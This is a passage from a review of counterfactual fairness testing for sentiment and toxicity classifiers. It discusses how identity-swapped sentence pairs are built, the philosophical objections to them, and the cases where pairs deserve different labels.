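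Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on the group, but later descriptions often omit this restriction. The 2025 survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* describes counterfactual fairness as getting the same decision in a world where race or gender differed and all other attributes stayed constant. BiasFinder's condition also holds everything but the protected features constant.

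Applying the fuller definition to a text means asking which other words would have been different if the group had been. If the woman in a story had been Jewish instead of Christian, she would probably not have gone to church on Sunday, and she might have had a different name. Identifying these changes requires a causal model of how the text came to be written as it was. Kusner and colleagues warn that such models are uncertain, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and the assumptions behind a counterfactual are in general impossible to refute, even with experiments on every variable. They advise treating a model as a provisional conjecture.

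The choice between the two kinds of edit affects results. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) made both kinds of edit to tables of medical and criminal records. One set changed only the entry for race. In the other, a language model also revised any entries it classed as affected by race. They used each set to adjust a prediction model's internal signals so that race would influence it less. With the race-only edits, the measured influence of race fell by 0.089 to 0.154 in three tests and rose by 0.165 in a fourth. With the fuller edits, it fell in all four, by 0.018 to 0.088, and the model generally lost less accuracy.

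The researchers argue that changing race alone can produce unrealistic records, so the model reacts partly to the oddity. The two sets also differed in size and filtering, which makes the comparison uncertain. The researchers discarded 32% of the fuller medical edits and 23% of the fuller criminal ones because those edits contradicted the causal structure they had estimated from the data. These records were not text, but a classifier could react to an odd sentence in the same way.

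### Templates, names and word swaps

In practice, few people who test text classifiers write down either a measure of similarity or a causal model. They choose a procedure for making pairs and treat its output as alike. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, whose experiments are on toxicity, makes this explicit. It calls a classifier f fair relative to a procedure Φ if

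|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the set of altered versions that the procedure makes from text x, and ε is the largest difference in scores that the tester will tolerate. The definition applies equally to sentiment. A classifier can pass with one procedure and fail with another, so a claim of fairness or bias is only as good as Φ.

The most controlled procedure is to write a template with a blank for the person. The Equity Evaluation Corpus contains 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates, and Kardkovács and colleagues count only 135 different words in it. A careful person can check that all 11 templates make sense with every term that might fill the blank. But the sentences average seven words and don't resemble what people write in reviews or reference letters.

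When a tester fills a template's blank with first names, the names suggest age and family background as well as sex or race. "Ethel" and "Jayden," for example, differ in age as well as sex. If the Black names on a tester's list are mostly common in poor families and the white names mostly common in rich ones, a classifier that reacts to social class will look as if it reacts to race. Using many names per group averages out the peculiarities of single names, such as a famous bearer, but it doesn't remove differences between the lists as a whole. To remove those, the tester has to match the lists by age and class.

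Names can also indicate the wrong group. In one of Kardkovács and colleagues' pairs, a "kind-hearted Muslim man" named Kiran becomes a "kind-hearted Jewish man" named David. The name Kiran comes from Sanskrit and is more common among Hindus and Sikhs than among Muslims. If a classifier scores the two sentences differently, the cause could be the stated religion or the one the name suggests.

Word swaps start from real text. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* uses a list of 50 identity terms and exchanges one for another wherever it occurs. This method can alter thousands of comments quickly, but it ignores what a word means in context. Neither "They bought a white house" nor "The White House denied the report" mentions anyone's race, yet exchanging "white" and "black" makes the first about a black house and the second about an institution that doesn't exist.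 "Straight" causes the same problem in a generated sentence that Kardkovács and colleagues found, about a cousin who "went straight to the court after school" to play basketball.

Swapping only the group name can leave the rest of the sentence unsuited to the new group. For example, replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", which is grammatical but describes unusual behaviour. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* gives "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" as a pair that needs more than one substitution.

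### Changing several words at once

Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, built a method for such cases. One example is "The statue of Christ is magnificent in the church." Swapping only one word puts a statue of Vishnu in a church or a statue of Christ in a temple. The program looks for words connected with age, disability, race, nationality, gender or religion, and replaces them one by one and in combination. It then uses a grammar checker and a language model to remove unrealistic sentences.

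The combinations include the version that a single swap misses, in which both the statue and the building change, along with many that nobody needs. From "She is going to church", the program makes versions with "he", with "temple", and with both. If only the version with both changes gets a new label, the cause could be gender, religion, or the two together. Comparing all the versions helps the tester, who can't tell from one pair alone which group mattered.

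A grammar checker also can't judge whether a sentence is realistic. In another example, Lohia takes "History of our nation only started when the white man arrived" and describes the versions with "black man" and "white woman" as realistic. But "the white man" is a set phrase for European colonists, so the new versions make a different historical claim, or none that a reader could identify.

Another step in the method undermines the comparison. To make more labels change, Lohia also finds the words that most influence the classifier and replaces some of them with their opposites. "He is a polite white man" then becomes "She is a rude black woman". A sentiment classifier should change its label when "polite" becomes "rude", but Lohia's method gives the new sentence the original's label and retrains the classifier on it. Lohia treats a larger share of changed labels as a sign that the method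 finds more unfairness, although some of those changes will be correct.

### Pairs written by language models

A language model can handle cases that a word list can't, such as "straight" used to mean "directly", or a change of religion that also requires a change of building. BTC-SAM, a method by Kardkovács and colleagues, uses a language model throughout. The user names a type of bias and some groups, such as gender with "he" and "she". The model, either ChatGPT-3.5 or the small open model Llama-3-8B, lists ideas stereotypically associated with each group, such as "leader" for men and "nurturer" for women. It writes sentences that combine a group with an idea. It then rewrites each sentence for the other group, under instructions to replace every reference to the first group and change nothing else. Further steps produce paraphrases and sentences on new topics.

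An automatic filter mainly removed sentences that the rewriting step had left unchanged. For instance, "The CEO addressed the company with a confident stance" was supposed to be about a man but never mentions one. Two of the researchers then judged the remaining sentences by hand.

The paper's counts do not add up. The filter removed 1,279 test cases, or 17.61%, which implies about 7,260 to begin with. The hand check removed another 635, for a total of 1,914, but the paper gives the total as 2,248 and does not account for the other 334. If all these figures refer to the same set of cases, between 26% and 31% of what the model wrote was unusable. For comparison, the paper cites a rate of 37.9% for BiasTestGPT, an earlier method that also has a language model write the sentences.

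These rates are a poor guide to the errors that matter most. A pair of identical sentences is useless but harmless, since an ordinary classifier will give both the same label. Pairs in which the model changed too much are harmful, and a check for unchanged sentences can't find them. In one example from Kardkovács and colleagues, the model turned a sentence about a Sunday school teacher who tells children stories from the Bible into one about a "Friday school" teacher and the Quran. The model had copied the pattern of a Christian phrase, and as far as the researchers know, Muslims have no recognized institution of that name. In another of their examples, the model replaced Latino friends on a night out with white ones by sending them to "the American club", which implies that Latinos are not American.

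Some harmful pairs survived both checks. The researchers print 18 pairs on which more than one classifier failed, three for each of six types of bias. One of them includes the painter. In another, a pastor in a church eats soup at a Ramadan celebration, while an imam in a mosque eats biryani. A third compares a halal deli in New York, famous for its biryani, with a halal deli in Manhattan, famous for its soup, and neither sentence mentions a person of any religion. A fourth changes a gay man into a heterosexual woman, which switches both sex and sexual orientation. The researchers list the deli sentence among the method's errors and say they have marked such cases in their data.

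Even a few faulty pairs can distort a result, because the rule counts only mismatches and faulty pairs produce more of them. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are faulty, and half of the faulty pairs and 5% of the sound ones get different labels, there will be 50 mismatches from faulty pairs and 45 from sound ones. More than half of the apparent evidence of bias then comes from a tenth of the pairs. Fixing this takes fairly little work, since someone can read the 95 mismatched pairs without reading the other 905.

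People write faulty pairs too. CrowS-Pairs is a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which crowdworkers contrasted a stereotype about a disadvantaged group with the same statement about an advantaged one. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined sets of this kind. Kardkovács and colleagues summarize its criticism with a sentence that calls Asians bad drivers because of the shape of their eyes. If "White people" replaces "Asians", the remark about eyes no longer fits. A model could treat the two sentences differently because one is a familiar slur and the other is nonsense. Blodgett and colleagues also warned that such a set may measure its writers' prejudices.

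Two newer sets start from CrowS-Pairs but discard its sentences. For CAFFE, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o mini reduce each pair to a topic and two groups, such as "emotional sensitivity, gay men, straight men", and then write new pairs of prompts from these. This removes leftovers such as the remark about eyes. The researchers corrected the topics by hand. For a pair that blamed a man's drunk driving on his race, they replaced the vague "attribution of behavior to identity" with "driving under the influence".

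Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, used the same method to produce 120,640 pairs, about 80 times as many as CrowS-Pairs contains. They checked the 1,508 sets of topic and groups in five one-hour sessions, or about twelve seconds per set. They don't describe checking the finished pairs. If GPT-4o mini made mistakes in only 5% of them, about 6,000 would be faulty.

On sentiment tasks, the three language models that CAFFE tested failed on 87% to 99% of the pairs. A pair failed if its two written answers were less than 90% similar by latent semantic analysis, which compares the vocabulary of texts, so these are not rates of label mismatch. In an earlier trial with GPT-4o mini, that measure flagged 75% of the pairs, while a measure based on a neural language model never flagged more than 6.3%. The researchers chose the measure that flagged the most pairs. They accept that some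 differences may be appropriate, and leave the final judgement to the tester. One of their prompts asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and its partner asks the same about straight men, but a well-informed person might answer the two questions differently.

### Whether anyone can switch a social category alone

Better editing could remove most of these faults. But some legal scholars and philosophers think there is a more basic problem, because nothing could count as changing a person's race while leaving everything else the same.

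The method they criticize is much older than tests of classifiers. In an audit study, researchers send employers matched applications that differ in a sign of the applicant's race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many regard such studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. Courts have reasoned similarly. Judea Pearl, whose theory of causal models Kusner and colleagues use, drew support from a ruling in an American employment case, according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019). Under that ruling, the question is whether the employer would have done the same to an employee of another race if "everything else had been the same".

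Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. Most social scientists hold that race is a social fact more than a biological one. To be Black in the United States is partly to have a certain place in a history and to meet certain expectations and treatment. Changing "only race" while holding all of that fixed changes little more than skin colour. But anyone who lets the history and treatment change as well is comparing two people with different lives, and can no longer say that everything else was the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) raises the first of these objections against Pearl's formula.

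Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the criticism to fairness research. They point out that every counterfactual requires a decision about what to hold fixed. In their example, a Latina woman named Nora earns $40,000 and is refused a loan, and they ask whether she would have got it if she had not been Latina. One could imagine a Nora with the same income and a different ethnicity, or one whose family never faced discrimination and who therefore earns more. The lender might refuse the first and accept the second. Facts about the lender don't determine which of them is "the same person except for ethnicity", and Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that in most cases it may not be possible to manipulate social categories in this way at all. They don't reject every use of counterfactuals, but they want researchers to state their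 choices and value judgements openly.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. One such change is putting a different name on a job application, which alters the race that the employer perceives. This is a reasonable defence of talking about race as a cause, but it leaves open which of the specific changes a tester should make, and Nora's case shows that the result can depend on that choice.

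Kohler-Hausmann's second argument would apply even if switching race were easy. "Discrimination" is what philosophers call a thick ethical concept, one that describes an action and judges it at the same time, as "cruel" does. Finding that race made a difference is therefore not enough to show discrimination, which also requires an account of what the category means in a society and a moral theory of what is fair. The argument behind the label mismatch rule relies on the premise that a mismatch treats someone unfairly to supply both.

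### Editing words instead of people

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* answers the objection directly, citing Kohler-Hausmann. It argues that its interventions are well defined because they change identity terms in a text, not the identities of actual people. The paper tests toxicity classifiers, but the reply works just as well for sentiment, since both sentences exist and the tester can run the classifier on each without imagining a different life for Nora. This reply is enough if the objection is that the comparison makes no sense.

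A drawback of the reply is that the result is then about words. If a classifier gives different labels to sentences about Lakisha and Emily, the tester has learned how it responds to two names, but not whether it misreads what Black people write. A classifier could ignore every name and identity term and still mislabel texts in a dialect that one group uses, just as the insurer that looked only at red cars passed the simple edit and still overcharged the group. The reply acknowledges that a model that cannot see identity terms may still discriminate through other signals in the text.

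The objection also applies to deciding which words to edit. BiasFinder's condition divides a text into its protected features and everything else. In a sentence about a Christian, it is unclear which part "church" belongs to. If it is part of the person's religion, the tester should change it too; otherwise, it should stay. Deciding this requires a view of what being Christian involves, which is the kind of account that Kohler-Hausmann says a theory of discrimination needs. A fixed list of 50 terms gives a clear answer only because whoever wrote the list has already made that decision.

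Social scientists have made a similar shift from studying a person's race to studying the signs of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that the predominant view in causal research now defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equates this with discrimination in the sense of unequal treatment. They observe that a great deal depends on whether the two are equivalent, because such studies can establish or discredit claims of discrimination. The same doubt applies to names in sentences. A reader may perceive an age, a class and a region in "Lakisha" as well as a race, and a classifier trained on what people write can pick up all of these associations. If a tester counts the associations as part of what race means socially, then changing the name changes much more than one thing.

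The assumption that two sentences differ only in the group they mention is safest for short artificial sentences and weakest for the texts that people actually want to classify. In "This man made me feel angry", only the word "man" depends on the person's sex. Swapping that word satisfies both the all-else-constant reading and Kusner and colleagues' fuller definition, and the dispute about social categories gives no reason to doubt that the sentences are otherwise alike. In a film review or a reference letter, many details may depend on who the person is, and an editor has to decide whether to change each one.

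## Pairs whose correct labels may differ

"That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ in a single word, but a toxicity classifier should treat them differently because only the first is a common insult. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues call such cases asymmetric. An asymmetric pair is a counterfactual pair whose two sentences should not, or need not, receive the same label. A classifier that labels both sentences correctly can therefore fail a label mismatch test.

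Garg and colleagues conclude that a fairness requirement should cover only pairs whose correct outputs match. They think a perfect rule for finding those pairs is difficult to define, because the size and direction of any difference between the correct outputs depend on the task and on the culture of the classifier's users.

### Measuring the gap and closing it

Their experiments concern toxicity and start from a pair of sentences that should get the same label. A classifier they had trained in the ordinary way gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

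Counterfactual token fairness, where a token is roughly a word, applies their limit on score differences to swaps of terms from their list of 50: |f(x) − f(x′)| must not exceed the tolerance ε for any comment x and any swapped version x′. To find out how far a classifier falls short, the researchers average the differences:

gap(x) = (1 / |Φ(x)|) Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|

The sum runs over all swapped versions x′ of the comment, and |Φ(x)| is their number. The ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and the versions with "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" scores of 0.02, 0.28 and 0.46. The gap for this sentence on those three swaps alone is (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52) / 3, or about 0.73. The gap for a dataset is the average over all comments that contain a listed term.

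The researchers trained their classifiers on a public set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tried three remedies. The simplest hides identity terms by replacing each with the same placeholder, so that the classifier can tell that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Another adds swapped examples to the training data and gives each the label of the original comment. The last penalizes score differences during training, by minimizing

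Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, y is the gold label, and x′ is one randomly chosen swap of comment x. The function g gives the score as log-odds, before the classifier converts it to a probability. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to log-odds of about +3.9 and −3.9, so the pair about gay and straight people adds about 7.8λ to the total. A larger λ pushes the two scores closer together.

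The table shows the scores of the two example sentences and the average gaps on short comments from a different forum, where people mention identity groups more often. The gaps cover the 35 terms that the remedies used in training.

| Training method | Gap, non-toxic comments | Gap, toxic comments | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
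| Identity terms hidden | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped examples added | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Differences penalized, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Hiding the terms reduced the gap to zero, but the classifier labeled both harmless sentences toxic at a decision threshold of 0.5. The penalty worked better because it closed the gap and gave both sentences low scores. But it helped much less with terms that did not appear in training. On 12 such terms, the gap on non-toxic comments fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

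None of the remedies made the classifiers noticeably worse overall. Every version scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one about 96% of the time. But among comments that contain identity terms, the classifiers with smaller gaps caught fewer toxic comments, although they also wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. The share of toxic comments caught also became less even across groups. With λ = 5, the average difference between two groups rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

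Asymmetric pairs explain part of the loss. The researchers compared the λ = 5 classifier with the ordinary one on toxic comments that contain identity terms. It missed 83 that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary one missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, and that none of the 20 did. So, by one person's judgement, about a third of the new misses were comments whose toxicity depended on the group they mentioned. The classifier may have missed the other 56 because the penalty removes a statistical clue. Toxic comments mention some groups unusually often, so an identity term helps predict toxicity even where it doesn't change the comment's meaning.

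### Equality for non-toxic comments only

Garg and colleagues foresaw this problem and tried to avoid it by requiring equal scores only for swaps of non-toxic comments. They had two reasons to expect fewer asymmetric pairs among these swaps. First, most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, and only one that happens to introduce a stereotyped group can make it toxic, whereas most swaps remove the insult from a comment that is toxic only because of a stereotype. For example, changing "Typical woman driver" to "Typical Buddhist driver" makes the comment puzzling rather than insulting. Second, stereotypes are more likely to appear in comments that attack the stereotyped group than in harmless comments about another group.

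The rule has exceptions. For example, the researchers note that a non-toxic comment about "black power" is likely to become toxic when "white" replaces "black", because "white power" is a racist slogan.

The workaround, which applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, failed for a different reason. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier stores each word as a list of numbers, and the easiest way to give "gay" and "straight" equal scores in harmless comments is to store them as nearly the same list. It then cannot distinguish them in an insult either. The researchers compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Identity terms had an average similarity of 0.25 after ordinary training. The penalty raised it to 0.87 with λ = 5, and to 0.81 when it covered only non-toxic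 comments.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, used the wording of each sentence to decide which swaps should count. In a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, for example, replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" should preserve the hate speech label, but replacing it with "women" should change the label. The researchers used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each version was, and required equal scores only when the swapped version was at least as probable as the original.

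To check the filter, three team members tried to identify the missing group in 500 posts where GPT-2 had rated the original term most probable. They chose correctly from four options 74.88% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In a harder test, they chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence and agreed with GPT-2 63.07% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-2 could therefore recognize strong stereotypes but did poorly on subtler cases. The filter's result also depends on which sentence the tester starts from. Any pair passes if the tester starts from the less probable sentence, because the other is at least as probable.

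The filter helped on neutral template sentences, where equal scores were clearly right. In one experiment, it cut the average gap in log-odds from 1.99 to 0.87, whereas Garg and colleagues' rule of using only non-toxic examples left the gap at 1.98. But the gap also fell, from 2.22 to 0.75, on stereotypical sentences, which the filter was supposed to exempt. This looks more like the spillover that Garg and colleagues regretted than the improvement Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues consider it to be, this time in a model that represents words according to their context and so could have treated the two kinds of sentence differently.

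### Sentiment has no safe label

The definitions and remedies for toxicity also apply to sentiment, as does the risk that a classifier merges two words internally, but the shortcut of exempting one label does not. Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs in sentiment classification too, but not necessarily with the same clear split by label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, by contrast, name sentiment analysis as a task in which group terms play no special role.

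They are right about "This man made me feel angry", but asymmetric pairs can occur under every sentiment label. Praise can be condescending to one group, a complaint can be sincere from one group and a joke from another, and a neutral statement of fact can be bad news for only some people. Requiring equal labels only for positive sentences, or only for neutral ones, would still include pairs that need not match. Testers can instead sort pairs by the identity term's role in the sentence.

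### Slurs and reclaimed words

Suppose a classifier labels "My cousin is queer" negative and "My cousin is straight" neutral. Many people use "queer" as a neutral word for themselves and their friends. If the writer uses it that way, neither sentence expresses any feeling and the labels should match. But if the writer uses it as a slur, the first sentence expresses contempt for the cousin and "negative" is right.

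In *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023) wrote a large set of sentences in which the identity term should not change the correct label, because other words carry all the emotion. One template is about a person who "told us all about recent wonderful events", and those events are wonderful whatever a reader thinks of the word "queer". SentiStrength, a tool that adds up scores from a word list, gives both "gay" and "queer" negative values, so it lowers the score whether the writer uses the word as an insult or with pride.

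In real posts, the right label depends on who is writing and to whom. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, distinguish "insular" reclamation, in which members of a group use a slur with each other to show camaraderie, from "pride" reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to the group. They collected 300 posts containing one of three slurs, and asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators to judge posts with a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Agreement was low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, at 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. The 21 annotators came from networks for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues do not claim they represent their communities. Even so, a single gold label would be hard to defend for many of these posts.

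Automatic systems do badly on the same posts. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems for content moderation, all much less capable than current ones. Agreement with the annotators' majority vote ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because the annotators barely agreed with each other and their majority vote is therefore unreliable. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, which is harder to excuse, though its makers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not posts. Adding a definition of reclaimed language to the instructions helped some systems and made others worse.

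These results are about moderation, but the same words can express contempt or affection, which is also a difference in sentiment. Classifiers also misread language other than slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that two toxicity classifiers flagged 7.81% and 31.16% of the examples in its collection of harmless queer slang.

To supply the missing context, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, use a post and its writer's profile to estimate how likely the writer is to be LGBTQ+. Their system can therefore label identical words differently for two writers. For sentiment that may be correct, since only one of them may be joking, but a wrong guess can lead the system to label a gay writer's joke as abuse. Testers who write their own sentences can avoid guessing by stating the speaker's identity in the sentence. "I'm queer and I loved this film" and "I'm straight and I loved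 this film" are both clearly positive, so a mismatch counts against the classifier.

### Praise that depends on low expectations

*When does a Compliment become Sexist?* (Jha and Mamidi, 2017) gives "They're probably surprised at how smart you are, for a girl" as an example of benevolent sexism, which presents a stereotype as a compliment. Changing "girl" to "boy" leaves the sentence rude, but it no longer draws on a familiar belief that the whole group is less intelligent. Sometimes the stereotype is only implied. "She is a very articulate Black woman" can suggest that the writer expected otherwise, but few readers would infer that from "She is a very articulate white woman".

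The argument for equal labels is that the writer's tone is the same. Jha and Mamidi define benevolent sexism as subjectively positive, and a word-list method they ran on such tweets rated 83% of them positive and 3% negative. If sentiment means the tone of the words, those positive ratings are mostly correct. The tweets are also condescending, but condescension belongs in a separate category, and Jha and Mamidi built a classifier that has one.

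But the argument fails if the label records how a reader reacts. A woman told she is clever for a girl may well feel insulted, and Jha and Mamidi cite an experiment in which benevolent sexism harmed women's performance on cognitive tasks more than open hostility did. The label could also differ if it records the writer's attitude to a target, because the writer praises one girl while disparaging girls in general.

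Writing about charity raises the same difficulty. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) quotes a businessman who, in kind words, challenges families with money to spare: "why not adopt poor families" and help them escape poverty? *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020), which introduced the dataset that contains the quotation, lists reasons why researchers consider such language harmful, including that it presents people in need as passive and waiting for a saviour, and that it tends to hide the causes of their problems. A company can label the sentence positive if it wants to know whether its donors feel generous, but it needs a different label if it wants to know how its appeal will strike the families it describes, and it should expect that label to change with the group.

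### News that is worse for one group

In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) tested two sentiment classifiers on sentences such as "What a sad day to be X". For each characteristic, such as religion or disability, they wrote 60 templates, 20 each with positive, neutral and negative sentiment, and gave each template the same gold label regardless of which group filled the blank. The classifiers' results varied most across disabilities and least across nationalities. They say even small differences can be concerning because the sentiment in such simple sentences is evident.

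A literal reading supports giving every version of "What a sad day to be X" the same label. The writer calls the day sad, and X doesn't change the meaning of "sad". A classifier that labels the version with "Muslim" negative and the one with "Christian" neutral has failed to account for "sad" in the second.

But people usually write such a sentence in response to an event. Suppose a court has just abolished same-sex marriage. "What a sad day to be gay" is then a sincere reaction to a loss, while "What a sad day to be straight" could be a joke or a straight person's expression of shame. If the label records how good the event is for the people named, it is negative for the first sentence and perhaps neutral for the second. If the label records the writer's mood, both could be negative, but only someone who knows about the ruling can tell. A tester can remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence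 that makes the event equally bad for both groups, or by stating that the label covers only the feeling the words express.

Positive templates can be asymmetric as well. Another of Czarnowska and colleagues' templates calls a summit "a wonderful event to celebrate" people of a given identity. If the identity is "deaf", the sentence reads as an ordinary announcement. If it is "white", many readers would suspect a racist gathering, for much the same reason that "white power" differs from "black power".

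In their results, "cis" (not transgender) caused the most trouble among the gender groups, and one of the classifiers rated positive sentences about cis people as less positive than those about other groups. This may be an ordinary error about an uncommon word. It may also be that a sentence about celebrating being cis invites an ironic reading, because people seldom hold events to do so. An average over 20 positive templates cannot separate the two explanations, but comparing the celebration template with one where irony is unlikely, such as "I liked that X writer", would help.

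### Bare mentions of sexuality and disability

Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017) reported that Google's sentiment tool gave negative scores to statements about being gay, and included the company's apology. Stating one's sexuality expresses no feeling about it and reports no misfortune, so under nearly every definition of sentiment the label should be the same for "gay" and "straight".

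Google and Amazon appear to have since corrected how their tools score the best-known terms. Ungless's summary for general readers, *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), reports that certain queer identity terms no longer affected the tools' scores, while less common ones such as "demisexual" still did. The word "loving" in "same gender loving", a term some Black people use for themselves, also distorted the tools' scores. "Loving" has a sentiment of its own, but a person who uses the full term is only stating who they are.

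The correct label is harder to decide for disability, because many people regard losing their sight or hearing as a misfortune. *Automated Ableism* (Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) tested two toxicity classifiers and four sentiment tools, including TextBlob, the tool that scored "I am a blind person" at −0.50. The study built 1,920 sentences from ten templates, such as "I have a X friend", and compared each with a version that mentioned no group. Adding common words for disabilities, such as "deaf" and "blind", lowered TextBlob's score by 0.21 on average. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" left TextBlob's average unchanged but lowered the score of VADER, another word-list tool, by 0.25.

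Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six systems are biased against people with disabilities, but the evidence is stronger for some tools than for others. Clinical terms lowered the score of Google's tool by 0.04, while everyday adjectives such as "new" and "big" lowered it by 0.05, so the drop was not specific to disability. The researchers also replaced "disability" and "disabled" in real Twitter and Reddit posts, sometimes with "good" or "great". If "Disabled people can't get into the building" becomes "Great people can't get into the building", a higher score is not evidence of bias, because the new sentence contains praise. The versions with "non-disabled" or "neurotypical" are a better comparison, and the disability terms generally scored lower than those too.

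The researchers define disability bias as treating a disabled person less favourably than someone without a disability "in similar circumstances". Fetzer (2023), in *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say*, quotes Narayanan Venkit's objection that the tools react to words such as "blind" regardless of context. In most of these cases, the correct label depends on context. In "My blind neighbour has a butterfly garden", the word only helps identify the neighbour, so the sentence should get the same label as the same sentence about a tall neighbour. But "My neighbour went blind last year" reports a loss. If the label records how good an event is, "negative" is reasonable, and the sentence needs a different label from "My neighbour went grey last year".

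Some disabled people would reject even that, since they see their disability as a difference, not a misfortune. Their objection is strongest for people who have lost nothing, such as those born deaf, and weaker for someone who has just lost their sight and writes that they are grieving. A label that records the writer's feeling avoids the dispute, because it leaves the judgement of the disability to the writer.

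### Politicians and parties swapped for their opponents

Sentiment tools often measure how the press covers politicians, so a tester may want to know whether a classifier favours one side. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." They then asked seven language models to classify the sentiment toward the politician. They argue that a reliable classifier should give a sentence the same label whatever name it contains. Every model gave some sentences different labels when the name changed, in all six languages they tried. On average, the models were more favourable to politicians of the left and centre than to those of the right and far right.

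It is reasonable to demand equal labels for that sentence, since anyone who helps to end a conflict deserves some credit. Elbouanani and colleagues also removed sentences in which the name could not be swapped, such as those containing "US President Donald Trump", which another name would make false. But swapping the name can change a sentence's sentiment even when the new sentence is grammatical and could be true. "X handled the crisis exactly as we have come to expect" is praise if the writer admires the politician and an insult if the writer despises them. A reader who knows the politician's record can make a good guess at which is meant, and a classifier that does the same isn't necessarily biased.

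The correct label also depends on what the label records. In *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (2026), Maab, Hassan and Haider had GPT-4o swap political targets for their opponents in sentences from American news. One original calls Black Lives Matter a religious cult that is hostile to Christianity, and the swapped version calls Christianity a cult that is hostile to Black Lives Matter. Both versions are negative toward the group they call a cult. But Maab and colleagues asked models whether sentences were biased and whether they leaned left, right or centre, and the two versions probably deserve opposite labels for leaning. They acknowledge that a swap may alter the political stance. One model's accuracy on leaning fell from 54% to 46% when they swapped the first target. If the swapped sentences kept their original gold labels, some of the answers newly marked wrong are correct.

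The same doubt affects a remedy that Elbouanani and colleagues tested. They replaced the politicians' names with invented ones that suggested the same gender, age and country, and the models became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. The real names may have caused the models to make errors. Alternatively, some of the labels that changed with the name may have been correct, and the researchers counted them as errors because they kept the original sentence's label for every name. Comparing the models' accuracy on the original names alone with accuracy on the invented ones would help to separate these explanations. If the original name is evidence of the writer's attitude, replacing it should make the models less accurate.

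## Who decides which pairs deserve the same label

Someone has to judge whether "What a sad day to be gay" and "What a sad day to be straight" deserve the same label. In sentiment research, that has usually been the person who wrote the sentences. Czarnowska and colleagues, for instance, gave every version of a template the same gold label, whichever group it mentioned. A researcher who wants other people's judgment must choose whom to ask, what to ask them, and what to do when they disagree. The most thorough attempts to collect such judgments concern toxicity.

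### What crowdworkers said about 720 pairs

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked paid online workers which comments a content moderator should treat alike. To make the pairs, they altered comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online posts with toxicity labels, in three ways. They replaced words, using a much longer list of terms than Garg and colleagues' 50. They used a program to blank out the words that most clearly showed which group a comment was about, and a text generator to fill the gaps with words about a different group. They also had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite comments to be about another group. This produced a pool of 100,000 pairs.

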